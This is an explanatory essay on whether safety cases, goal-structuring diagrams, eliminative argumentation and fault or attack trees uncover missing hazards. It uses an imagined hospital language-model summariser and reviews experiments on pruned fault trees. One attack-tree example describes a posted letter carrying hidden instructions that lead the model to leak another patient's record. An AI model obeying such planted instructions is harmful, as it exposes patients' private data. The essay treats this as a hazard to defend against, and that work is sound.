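# Do structured safety arguments find missing hazards or only document known ones?

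## What safety arguments and failure trees are, and what counts as finding a hazard

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers write safety cases for railways, aircraft, nuclear plants, oil platforms and medical devices, often because a regulator will not approve the system without one. More recently, researchers have begun writing them for advanced AI models. The wider term "assurance case" also covers arguments about security and reliability. Engineers also draw fault trees, which work back from one unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and attack trees, which do the same for an attacker's goal.

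A safety argument can deal only with the hazards its writers put into it, so a safety case that treats three hazards thoroughly and omits a fourth may be clear and well evidenced but still wrong. If writing the case tends to reveal the fourth hazard, the work makes the system safer. Otherwise it only records what the engineers already knew. A regulator can check that record and a new employee can learn from it, but the unknown hazard remains. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins looked for research on whether safety cases improve safety enough to justify the money and effort, and found very little. All three work at the University of York, where much of the method originated.

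Habli and colleagues trace the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. It spread after disasters. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists among them the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Engineers at Bell Labs devised fault trees in the early 1960s to analyse a missile system. The theory of argument came from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in 1958 described a "warrant" as the reason that data support a claim, and a "rebuttal" as the circumstances in which the claim fails. In the 1990s researchers at York and at the safety consultancy Adelard built on Toulmin's model to develop the two diagram languages that most safety cases now use.

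### A summariser on a hospital ward

Suppose a hospital wants to give its doctors a language model that reads a patient's notes and writes a half-page summary before the ward round. The project team lists three hazards:

1. The summary omits an allergy that is in the notes.
2. The summary gives an invented dosage, one that appears nowhere in the notes.
3. The summary contains text from another patient's record.

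The hospital is imaginary, but its situation is ordinary. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health* covers AI that writes clinical notes. It lists missing critical information, incorrect information and delayed outputs as examples of clinical hazards, and tells organisations that adopt such a product to develop a safety case and a hazard log.

A hazard is a state or source of potential harm. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines it more narrowly as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. In its example of a nuclear plant, the hazard is a release of radioactive material. The wind and the position of the nearest city also affect whether the release kills anyone, but engineers can control only the release. On the ward, the hazard is a summary that omits the allergy, and whether the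 patient comes to harm depends on what the doctor prescribes next.

A failure mode is a particular way in which a part, a model or a procedure goes wrong. For example, the software that prepares the notes might skip scanned letters, so the model never receives an allergy that a family doctor reported by post. Several failure modes can cause the same hazard, and Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to confuse the two levels. They class "brake failure" as a cause of a hazard, not a hazard. A hazard can also arise when no part has failed. Their examples include the Mars Polar Lander, whose leg sensors produced false signals as the legs unfolded. Engineers expected such signals, but nobody had written them into the software requirements. The software registered them as a touchdown and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface.

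A team that learns of the skipped letters has found a new route to a hazard already on its list. That may be well worth knowing, but it is a smaller finding than a hazard nobody had listed. A study that counts "issues" may add the two together.

### From hazard analysis to hazard log to argument

Hazard analysis is the general name for engineering procedures whose stated purpose is to discover hazards. Three are common enough to introduce here.

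In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), analysts combine guidewords such as "no", "insufficient" or "incorrect" with the quantities that matter in a system, like coolant in a chemical plant, and consider whether each combination could occur in each component. On the ward, "insufficient medication list" could describe a list that stops halfway. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is simpler. Analysts list the possible failures, usually part by part, and write down the consequences of each.

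System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines how a system is controlled. Analysts state the losses and hazards they care about, then draw the system as a set of feedback loops in which people and software issue commands and receive information. For each command, they consider whether harm could follow if nobody gives it, if somebody does, if it comes too early, too late or out of order, or if it stops too soon (Thomas 2020, *STPA Introduction*). Finally, they work out how each unsafe command could come about. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found all the causal scenarios that older methods found, and many more. They are proponents of the method and refer readers to presentations at their own workshops for details, so the claim needs independent support. STPA also relies on people to think of the initial list of hazards, though its authors expect analysts to revise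 the list as they go.

The findings go into a hazard log, a register used to track each hazard through the project. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires a supplier's log to cover every identified hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring. The safety argument is then based on the log. Hawkins shows the usual pattern with an insulin pump whose log has three entries: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The author supports it hazard by hazard, writing one claim beneath it for each entry in the log.

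When a team works in this order, a hazard that the analysis missed has no entry in the log, so it gets no branch of the argument and no evidence. The team is supposed to have found the hazards before it writes the argument. Hawkins wants to change the sequence so that authors stop at each level of the argument and look for reasons why it might fail, but he presents this as a remedy for current practice, in which people mostly leave such challenges to a review at the end.

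AI makes hazards harder to identify. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that traditional safety cases rely on predictable behaviour and assume that engineers have analysed all the hazards. Developers of a large language model learn what it can do after they have trained it. Its behaviour varies with the wording of a request, and a supplier may update it without telling the hospital. NHS England also warns in its guidance on scribing products that they may introduce new functions unintentionally. A complete hazard log for the summariser could therefore be incomplete a month later, even if nobody at the hospital had changed anything.

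### The argument in two notations

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a diagram language from York that breaks a safety claim into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. Its reference document is SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British community interest company. The summariser's argument needs these elements:

| Element | Shape | Content |
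|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | Rectangle | The summariser is acceptably safe for doctors preparing a ward round |
| Context 1 | Rounded box | This version of the model, on this ward, with the full notes still open to the doctor |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue over each hazard in the hazard log |
| Context 2 | Rounded box | The hazard log, with three entries |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | The log contains all credible hazards |
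| Goal 2 | Rectangle | The risk from omitted allergies is acceptably low |
| Evidence for goal 2 | Circle | Pharmacists' comparison of trial summaries with the full notes |
| Goal 3 | Rectangle | The risk from invented dosages is acceptably low |
| Evidence for goal 3 | Circle | Test report on software that blocks any dose absent from the notes |
| Goal 4 | Rectangle | The risk from other patients' text is acceptably low |
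| Evidence for goal 4 | Circle | Test report showing that the model receives one patient's record at a time |

Solid arrows run from goal 1 through the strategy to goals 2, 3 and 4, and from each of these goals to its evidence, which GSN calls a "solution". Hollow arrows attach the context and the assumption.

Suppose the model tells a doctor that a patient takes a blood thinner that a colleague stopped last month. The notes contain the drug and the dose, so the blocking software lets the sentence through. The sentence isn't about an allergy, and the record is the right patient's. Goals 2, 3 and 4 are still true and their evidence is still good, but goal 1 is false.

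The error is in the assumption. SCSC defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement", and its own example is that all credible hazards have been identified. An author can therefore put the completeness of the hazard list in the one kind of box that needs no support. A careful author would make it a goal and cite evidence about how the team compiled the log, but the notation does not require this. SCSC acknowledges that GSN documents an argument somebody asserts and does not make that argument true. The main benefit SCSC claims is better understanding among the people who read the case, which leads to better debate. If a diagram does lead to a missing hazard, it probably does so through that debate.

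Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) divides the same material differently. In Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a claim is a statement that can be true or false, evidence is a reference to something like a test report, and an argument describes how the one supports the other. Adelard makes the argument box optional but often recommends it. The branch on allergies would read:

- Claim: the risk from omitted allergies is acceptably low on this ward.
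- Argument: the trial used typical notes from this ward, so summaries in daily use should omit allergies about as rarely as the trial summaries did.
- Evidence: the pharmacists' report.

Writing the reasoning out like that makes it easier to challenge. A reader might object that the trial used only typed notes, while a fifth of the ward's patients arrive with scanned letters. Such an objection is called a defeater, a stated reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. Hawkins distinguishes a rebuttal, which is a reason to think the claim is false, from an undercutting challenge, which is a reason to think the support doesn't establish the claim, even if the claim is true. A summary that dropped a penicillin allergy last week would rebut the claim about allergies, while the objection about scanned letters undercuts it. GSN has a dashed arrow for such challenges and a cross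 for any element that one of them defeats. A method called eliminative argumentation builds the whole case out of defeaters and the attempts to remove them.

One of Adelard's sample claims, which is relevant to the blood thinner, states that all identified hazards are adequately managed in the hazard log. Because the claim covers only identified hazards, it can be true even if the log omits the system's worst hazard.

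### Fault trees and attack trees

Ruijters and Stoelinga, in *Fault Tree Analysis*, describe a fault tree as a diagram of events and gates. At the top stands the event under analysis. Below it, an AND gate means that all of its inputs must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. The lowest entries are basic events, which the analyst does not break down further. For the first hazard on the ward, a small tree might look like this:

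```
Doctor relies on a summary that omits an allergy
└─ AND
   ├─ Summary omits the allergy
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ Model drops the allergy from notes it received
   │     └─ Allergy is in a scanned letter the model did not receive
   └─ Doctor does not open the full notes
```

A minimal cut set is a group of basic events that together produce the top event, with every event in the group needed to produce it. This example has two such sets, and both include the doctor not opening the notes. The other event is the model dropping the allergy in one set and the letter never reaching the model in the other. The hospital therefore depends heavily on the doctor's check.

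Cut sets can surprise people who know every component. Ruijters and Stoelinga draw a tree for a computer with two processors, either of which can keep it running, and one power supply that feeds both. The supply appears on each side of the AND gate, so its failure alone stops the computer when the computer is in use. A designer might have counted the second processor as full protection. But someone had to write down the top event, "system failure", before the analysis began. More work on the ward's allergy tree will not lead to the blood thinner, because that hazard belongs under a different top event.

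Fault trees can also serve as evidence in safety arguments. SCSC's example is a fault tree for a hazard labelled H1, which an author would cite beneath the claim about that hazard.

Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, used the same form for security, with the attacker's goal at the root. His first example is a safe. A thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open or tamper with its installation. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which has two necessary parts: listening to the owner's conversation, and getting the owner to say the number. The analyst can then give each step a value such as its cost. An OR node takes the cost of its cheapest branch and an AND node the sum of its branches, so the cheapest attack emerges at the root. For the third hazard on the ward, the tree could begin as follows:

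```
Attacker obtains text from another patient's record
└─ OR
   ├─ Attacker logs in with a stolen staff password
   └─ AND
      ├─ Attacker posts the hospital a letter with hidden instructions to the model
      ├─ Model can open other patients' records while it writes
      └─ Attacker can get a copy of the summary
```

If the engineers make sure that the model can open only one record at a time, the second branch closes.

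Schneier's method for building a tree relies mostly on the analyst's own thinking. The analyst tries to think of every attack on the goal, adds each one to the tree, and repeats this at each level down. Another person then reviews the tree and may add more attacks, and the process can take several months. Schneier concedes that the analyst may still miss an attack. He also reports that trees change people's minds. Users of the email encryption program PGP worried about the length of their keys, but a tree made it obvious that recording the victim's keystrokes was far easier than breaking the encryption. This new ranking was useful, but security specialists already knew about the attacks.

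### Three questions and a comparison

People who write about these methods mean very different things when they say an analysis "found" hazards. To sort these claims, it helps to ask whether the hazard was new to the documents, whether it was new to the engineers, and whether finding it changed the system's design or use.

A hazard is new to the documents if it is absent from the written record that the analysts worked from. This is the easiest test to apply, since anyone can compare the log before and after, but it is also the weakest, because people may already know of a hazard that the log lacks. In Hawkins's insulin pump example, the author notes while challenging the argument that the log lacks a fourth hazard, an allergic reaction to the pump's materials, and adds it. People already knew of that hazard from earlier use of insulin pumps, so the exercise only brought the log up to date.

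A hazard is new to the engineers only if the people who built or ran the system did not know of it. Documents cannot establish this, because engineers know a good deal that they never write down. Someone has to ask them, preferably before the analysis, since people who have just heard of a hazard tend to feel that they knew it all along. A hazard that is new to an outside analyst may already be familiar to people who work with the system. For example, the pharmacists on the ward might have complained for weeks about stopped drugs in the summaries without anyone telling the team that kept the log. In a classroom experiment on an imaginary system, the question cannot be answered because there are no such engineers to ask.

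The third question is what happened afterwards. The hospital might make the software compare each drug with the current prescription chart, tell doctors not to use the summary for medication, or keep the summariser off wards where patients take blood thinners. If the hazard is only recorded in the log, patients are no safer. A finding can still be worthwhile if nothing changes, since engineers may examine the hazard and reasonably decide that existing protection is enough. Changes can also happen without any discovery. For example, someone writing an argument may see that the evidence on a known hazard is thin, and the team may then run another test. That is a benefit of the argument, and Hawkins includes influencing the system among his aims for a good safety case, but it does not show that arguments find hazards.

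Even a hazard that passes all three tests may be weak evidence for the method if a plain checklist or an unaided review would also have found it. A pharmacist who read twenty summaries alongside the notes would have had a fair chance of spotting the blood thinner, and a checklist with a line about stopped medicines would have caught it sooner. Habli and colleagues make the general point that a safety case takes resources that might have gone to other safety work, so it matters whether it does better than the alternatives, and where and how. A fair comparison would give the checklist the same people and the same hours.

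The same care applies within a single project. If a team runs an STPA in spring and draws its GSN argument in summer, the STPA gets credit for the hazards found in spring, even though they will all appear in the finished safety case. Distinguishing them from hazards found while drawing the argument requires a record of when each hazard entered the log and what people were doing at the time.

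## How an argument could reveal a missing hazard, and how it could hide one

Many safety arguments come down to one inference. Cassano and Maibaum, in *Dotting the Is and Crossing the Ts*, put it in two lines: engineers have mitigated all the identified hazards, therefore the system is safe. The premise is about the hazards somebody identified, while the conclusion is about every hazard the system has, so the argument needs another premise to connect them. Write L for the set of hazards in the log and H for the set of hazards that matter, meaning those that could make the system unacceptably dangerous:

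1. The risk from every hazard in L is acceptably low.
2. Every hazard in H is also in L.
3. Therefore the risk from every hazard in H is acceptably low.

On the hospital ward, L contains the three hazards in the log, and H contains at least one more, the stopped blood thinner. Testing another thousand allergies would strengthen line 1 but not line 2. The team would also have to add up the risks, since three risks that are each tolerable may be too much together, but it at least knows about those three.

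### The claim that the list is complete

Some methods, such as Assurance 2.0, give line 2 its own place in the diagram. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes the method in detail. An author who splits a claim into several cases adds a "sideclaim" that no other cases need considering. The main claim counts as true only if the sideclaim and all the subclaims are true.

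The method also defines doubt as one minus confidence. By default, the doubt in a claim is the sum of the doubts in whatever supports it. Suppose the ward's team has a doubt of 0.01 about each of its three hazards and 0.20 about the completeness of the list. The doubt in the top claim is then 0.23. If the team halves its doubt about all three hazards, the total falls only to 0.215. If it instead treats completeness as certain, the total falls to 0.03, even though nobody has looked for a fourth hazard.

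The completeness claim is hard to support. For his insulin pump, Hawkins proposes an argument about how the log was made (a rigorous process, qualified people, thorough review) and a scheme for users to report new hazards. But qualified people can follow a rigorous process and still miss something, and the reporting scheme works only once patients are using the pump. However many meetings the team holds, it can't prove the claim, and one new hazard would refute it. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that hazard analysis "can never be declared perfect".

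Even so, an author who has to support the claim may look for hazards. The ward's team might read incident reports from other hospitals and find a case like the stopped blood thinner. The author might instead cite the minutes of last spring's HAZOP. A reviewer may well accept them, but the team would learn nothing. Whether the claim leads to a discovery therefore depends on what evidence reviewers accept.

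In Hawkins's example, the general challenge that the process may have missed a hazard leads only to the process argument and the reporting scheme, neither of which adds anything to the hazard log at that stage. The allergic reaction does change the log, but nobody could have derived it from the diagram, and the argument only gave someone an occasion to mention it.

### Challenging the context and the wording

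A safety argument also records the conditions under which its claims hold, and a reader can question those. In the ward's diagram, the doctor has the full notes open. Suppose a nurse asks when the notes would not be open, and someone answers that the records system goes down for maintenance some nights, so staff print the summaries beforehand. On those nights, doctors prescribe from a half-page summary with nothing to check it against. This hazard is new to the documents and perhaps to the project team, though the night staff already knew about the printing.

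Hawkins raises three challenges of this kind. The design document may not match the pump as manufactured, users may modify the pump, and users may not follow the guide. His imagined developers dismiss the second challenge because their tests show that the pump is tamper-proof. To address the third, they add claims about training and audits, which the operators will have to support with evidence once the pump is in service.

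Sometimes an argument is incomplete because a word in its claim is vague. Bloomfield and colleagues imagine an electrician who has installed a light and argues that it is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK. A reviewer objects that this is not enough, since any of the three might work today and fail soon. The electrician can reply that the bulb is a long-life LED, but has no answer yet for the switch and the wiring. The top claim is unsupported until the electrician defines "OK" to include future use and argues for that too. The example is only an illustration, and every electrician knows that parts wear out, but it shows how a dispute over whether a list of components is complete can change how people understand the claim.

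Bloomfield and colleagues' other example is a system with two redundant subsystems, A and B, either of which is enough for safety. They require the argument to cover three cases, in which only A works, only B works, or both work. They don't accept the simpler argument that the system is safe because A or B works, since nobody knows in advance which one will be working. They include the third case because two working subsystems might interfere with each other. An engineer who thinks only about failures could easily leave it out, so here the logic of the argument leads directly to a possible hazard.

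### Arguing that the system is unsafe

Eliminative argumentation tests a claim by looking for reasons it might be false. Francis Bacon proposed in 1620 that one could establish a scientific theory by refuting every such reason. In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein applied the idea to assurance cases to decide how much confidence a case deserves. In his 2015 slides, *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, Goodenough defines confidence as the "absence of doubt" and gives the presence of a hazard as an example of a doubt about a safety claim.

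Besides rebutting and undercutting defeaters, practitioners use the term "undermining" defeater for a reason why evidence might be unreliable, such as a pharmacist having checked the trial summaries in a hurry. People writing an argument keep challenging their own answers until they reach a stopping point. According to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024), they may stop challenging an inference and mark it "Is OK" when its premise is deductively equivalent to its conclusion.

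Assurance 2.0 favours positive arguments but lets anyone attach a doubt, called a defeater, to any part of one. The doubt can be as vague as a feeling that something is missing. Until somebody investigates it, the claim it affects counts as "unsupported", as does every claim that depends on that claim, up to the top. The authors then have to refute the doubt, change the argument or the system, or justify accepting the doubt as a small residual risk. The method also provides for a countercase, an assurance case for the opposite of the top claim.

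A countercase could plausibly reveal new hazards because it gives its writer a reason to look outside the log. Someone told to argue that the ward's summariser is unsafe will make little progress with allergies, dosages or other patients' text, where the evidence of safety is good.

The logical gap remains, however. Suppose the authors list doubts D1 to Dn and eliminate them all. They may conclude that the system is safe only if

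unsafe → (D1 or D2 or … or Dn),

that is, only if every way of being unsafe appears among the doubts. This is line 2 again, with doubts in place of hazards. Goodenough writes that an eliminative argument identifies all sources of doubt, which states the requirement without giving a way to meet it. Bloomfield and colleagues say that some defeaters may reveal hazards nobody had considered. They compare the search for defeaters to hazard analysis, but leave systematic methods of searching to a separate document.

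The question is still unsettled in practice. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and finds that engineers still handle defeaters in ad hoc ways and document them poorly. It proposes that teams fill in a standard card for each defeater, recording who found it, how, and what prompted it. An investigator could use these records to tell whether someone found a hazard while building the argument or already knew about it. The paper applies the cards to two example systems and leaves user studies for later.

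BlackBerry QNX reported in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) that it had prepared six assurance cases for its certified operating system between 2010 and 2016, all of which satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, its engineers added eliminative argumentation to GSN and found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed. Some needed lengthy changes to the company's processes, and QNX sent the certification body thirteen formal requests for time to make them.

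The safety engineers found one problem by rewording a question. Programmers had to publish the results of an automated code check whenever they submitted code for review. In earlier years the safety engineers had asked whether people followed this process, and programmers said yes. In 2018 the safety engineers asked, "can you think of any occasion when the process was not followed". Some programmers then said that colleagues did not always repeat the check after revising their code. This had bothered them for some time, but the documents had not recorded it.

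Hobbs's other two examples are late bug reports to customers and fault tests that did not represent real random errors. The exercise led QNX to start tracking the reports and improving the tests. But all three examples are weaknesses in procedure or testing, not hazards, and Hobbs concedes that ordinary audits could have found them. He writes about his own company, and nobody gave a second team the inverted questions without the notation. The questions may account for most of what the exercise found, and they would fit on a checklist.

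### An AND gate on the ward

Fault trees offer a different opportunity, because a probability calculation depends on how the causes are related. Consider the ward's second hazard before the hospital adds its blocking software:

```
Patient receives a wrong dose because of the summary
└─ AND
   ├─ Model writes a wrong dose            0.01
   └─ Clinician misses the wrong dose      0.10
```

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.001, or one summary in a thousand. This is correct only if the events are independent, so that clinicians are no more likely to miss an error when the model is more likely to make one.

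An analyst who wonders whether that is true might ask what could make both events more likely at once. A busy ward could. Staff write hurried, abbreviated notes, from which the model makes more mistakes, and the clinicians reading the summaries have less time to check them. Suppose 20% of summaries come from busy periods, and that the two events are independent within each kind of period:

| Period | Share of summaries | Model errs | Clinician misses it | Both |
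|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 20% | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.012 |
| Other | 80% | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.000125 |
| Whole ward | 100% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.0025 |

The averages for the two causes are the same as before, but the chance of both occurring together is (0.2 × 0.012) + (0.8 × 0.000125) = 0.0025, two and a half times the first estimate. Over the whole ward, clinicians miss a quarter of the model's wrong doses rather than a tenth, because the errors cluster in busy periods, when clinicians check least. These periods account for 96% of the harm.

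This finding would be valuable because the hospital could then switch the summariser off when the ward is overloaded, or have a pharmacist check every dose at those times. But the team has found a shared cause of a hazard already in its log, and found it because someone asked about independence. An analyst who multiplied the averages would have drawn the same tree and been reassured.

Like the allergy tree, this one covers only the causes of its top event. If the analyst asked where wrong doses come from, mixed-up records might appear as one source, but the tree would still leave out a summary that gives correct doses but includes another patient's diagnosis.

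A fault tree can be incomplete even when its top event is right. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson describes an assessment of the danger of inadvertent launch in a new missile defence system. The assessment used STPA, the hazard analysis method she developed, and found so many scenarios that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of them, every component worked as intended, and the danger came from cases missing from the software or from obscure timing. Leveson says fault trees could not have found these scenarios, which is too strong because an analyst can write any event into a tree. Her claim is more plausible as a description of practice, since analysts who fill their trees with component failures will not find accidents in which no component fails.

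### What a finished diagram leaves out of sight

In *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments*, Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani use STPA to find hazardous control actions and GSN for the documentation. With that division, anything the analysts miss is also missing from the argument. The people writing the argument may also become less likely to notice the omission, because each listed hazard now has a claim, a strategy and a test report, and nothing shows that another hazard is missing.

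Software can add to this impression. The tool for Assurance 2.0 checks whether an argument is valid, meaning that its claims fit together, regardless of their content. It also treats each step of reasoning as sound unless someone attaches a defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues chose this design so that people would record their reasons for objecting, and they expect developers to raise doubts vigorously. If nobody does, the tool passes both weak and strong claims of completeness.

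Psychologists have removed branches from fault trees to study how far people mistake a tidy diagram for a complete one. Work on the diagram may also take time away from making the system safe. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate safety arguments and little time on safety itself, and cites the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft.

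### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson of MIT is the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she uses the term only for an argument for why a system is safe, and her main objection is to the goal of showing safety. In her slides she writes that "there is always a way to argue that something is safe", whether or not it is. People who set out to prove that a system is safe will focus on evidence that it is, and will interpret evidence to confirm it. She proposes that certification no longer be based on such arguments. On the ward, a team asked to show that the summariser is safe would plan tests of allergies and dosages, and would have no reason to look for stopped drugs.

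Hobbs makes the same complaint about GSN, in which the analyst sets out to argue that the system is safe. As evidence he cites his earlier paper, *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), which describes an experiment on whether the choice of notation influences an argument's structure. An effect on structure would not by itself show that authors overlook hazards. Unlike Leveson, Hobbs would keep the argument but reverse the bias by asking engineers to argue that the system is unsafe.

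On the System Safety mailing list, Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University (2014, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*) doubted that confirmation bias has anything to do with safety cases in particular. He points out that assessors everywhere receive documents full of arguments and evidence, whatever the regulator calls them. He knows companies that submit the same material for the same equipment to both civil aviation authorities and safety case regulators, and he sees no difference in how assessors approach it. He also cites a study in which confirmation bias did not affect people's ability to detect logical fallacies.

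Ladkin's comparison is a good answer to the claim that safety cases are worse than other regimes, but it helps less with missing hazards, because a bias that affects every regime still affects safety cases. An argument with an incomplete hazard list may also contain no fallacy, only a false premise, so an assessor who is excellent at logic could approve it. Tracy White, who has written several safety cases, replied in the same discussion that authors do set out to argue for safety but can claim only what the evidence supports (White, 2014). That discipline applies to hazards on the list, but it does not lead anyone to evidence about a hazard they have not thought of.

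The participants also disagreed about the alternative. Les Chambers, who had written a safety case for an underground railway, argued that any regime is vulnerable because developers always select the facts they give to a regulator. Leveson (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, answered that engineers who must follow a prescribed process are not subject to the bias, since they don't choose what to submit. A prescribed process does remove that choice, but people still carry it out, and Chambers had already observed that beautiful paperwork often has no bearing on whether a review was effective.

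Other replies rely on reviewers. Ferrell (2014) says that in American civil aviation, several specialists check most of the compliance data, and at least one is supposed to be free of cost and schedule pressure. He sees no reason why safety cases should differ. Peter Wilkinson, who helped to develop Britain's offshore safety case regime, accepts that Leveson makes important points about bias. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he says this is why British and Australian regulators put so much emphasis on challenging the documents.

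Wilkinson also quotes a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that Britain's safety case regulations improved hazard identification. Vectra attributed this largely to the need to review systems and processes systematically, which some organisations had never done. If so, companies found hazards because the regulations made them do the analysis, and the argument they wrote afterwards may have added little.

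The York researchers accept part of the criticism. Habli and colleagues call the risk of confirmation bias credible but reject the idea that engineers always wait until the end of development to produce safety cases. Hawkins agrees that many do wait until then, when the case can no longer influence the design and the pressure to show that the system is safe is greatest. He therefore wants developers to start his level-by-level challenges during design. If the ward's team learned about stopped drugs at that stage, it could still connect the summariser to the prescription chart, whereas after launch it might only be able to add a warning.

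Starting earlier gives the team more time to act on a new hazard, but the people challenging the argument also wrote it, so they have the same gaps in their knowledge. Hawkins therefore adds independent review, partly because outsiders bring counter-evidence from elsewhere. For advanced AI, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) similarly recommends challengers from inside and outside the company whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the developer's reasoning. Hawkins has so far illustrated his method only on the simplified pump, and lists trials by independent developers on more complex systems as further work.

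## Controlled experiments on fault trees and attack trees

In some experiments, researchers give people a tree that someone else drew and test whether they notice what is missing. People have done badly at this. In other experiments, people draw the trees themselves, usually of attacks on a computer system, and researchers count the threats they list. People who draw attack trees have found more threats than people who use a rival type of diagram.

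### A car that fails to start

In *Fault Trees* (2012, first published in 1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied how people judge a fault tree for the event "a car fails to start". The full tree had six named branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief. These branches contained more specific causes, such as lights left on overnight. A seventh branch covered "all other problems".

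The participants, at first college students, each estimated how many of every 100 starting failures were due to each branch. One group saw the full tree, and two other groups saw trees with three branches removed. The experimenters warned everyone in the instructions that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

Students who saw the full tree attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to "all other problems". If students whose tree lacked the first three of those branches had noticed the gap, they would have attributed the sum of all four shares, 46.8%, to "all other problems". They attributed 14.0% to it, and moved most of the omitted branches' share to the branches still shown. The battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%, and the fuel system's from 19.3% to 30.9%.

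The experimenters then repeated the study with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) give the figures for both groups in *Facts vs. Fears*. The last column below, calculated from these figures, shows how much of the missing branches' share people moved to "all other problems". A value of 100% would mean that they had allowed for everything the tree left out.

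| Who saw the pruned tree | Missing branches | Given to other problems | Should have given | Part of the missing share moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

"Should" here means consistent with the estimates of people who saw the full tree. For the mechanics, that comparison group had only 13 people. The experimenters did not compare any estimates with repair records, so the study doesn't show whose estimates were accurate.

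Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about two fifths of the missing share and the students with the same tree moved only a sixth, though the groups were small and some of the difference may be chance. Even so, the mechanics gave the missing branches less than half the weight that colleagues who saw those branches did, although they were familiar with ignition faults.

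A second study with pruned trees had the same result. It also found that people who saw a pruned tree judged starting failures from all causes to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did. If a hospital board deciding whether to approve the ward's summariser read a tree of its possible harms with no branch for stopped drugs, the board might overlook those drugs and also think the summariser safer overall.

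People also judged a part of the system to be more important when the experimenters presented its branch as two separate branches. Adding detail to the whole tree, or to some branches, had little effect. An analyst who splits a familiar hazard into several branches may therefore make it seem more important than an unfamiliar hazard shown in a single box.

The participants gave estimates, however, and were not asked to name the missing branches. A mechanic who gave too little to "all other problems" might still have said "ignition" at once if asked what was missing. The result is good evidence that a reader's impression of completeness is unreliable, but weaker evidence about what people find when they search. A working analyst can also add branches, which these participants could not.

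### Why readers overlook the missing branches

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations:

- **Availability:** People judge a cause to be common if examples come to mind easily. Without an "ignition" branch in front of them, they think of fewer ignition faults.
- **Ambiguity:** A cause may fit more than one branch. If a car only clicks when the driver turns the key, the starter motor may be at fault, but a reader whose tree has no starting branch may count the problem under the battery.
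- **Credibility:** Readers may assume that whoever drew the tree included every important cause, so that anything absent must be rare.

To separate the effects of availability, ambiguity and credibility, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was. They also observed how people thought of causes and, separately, how they sorted causes into categories. Availability was a broad source of error, and ambiguity added to the error where causes or categories were unclear. Credibility explained none of the error, even though participants had clear ideas about what a credible fault tree looks like.

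Fischhoff and his colleagues warned readers that the tree was incomplete, but readers still overlooked missing causes. This suggests that misplaced trust in the tree's author was not the reason. Readers seem to need reminders of the particular causes that are missing, but an author who could supply those reminders would already have put the causes in the tree.

In the first of four experiments, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate than people who knew less, though even they did not fully allow for the omissions. This agrees with the difference between the mechanics and the students.

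In its second experiment, people who had to think of more reasons for a failure gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than people who had to think of fewer. They found the longer list harder to produce and seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that other problems were rare. In two further experiments, difficulty had this effect on people who knew less about the subject, while those who knew more relied on the reasons they had recalled. Asking for more causes in a hazard meeting could therefore lead some participants to give less weight to causes not on the list.

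On the ward, a chairman might ask the project team for ten more hazards. The team struggles to find six, gets stuck, and concludes that the log must be nearly complete. The six hazards could be genuine and useful, but difficulty finding more does not show that few remain. An exercise can therefore lengthen a hazard list and also leave people too confident in it.

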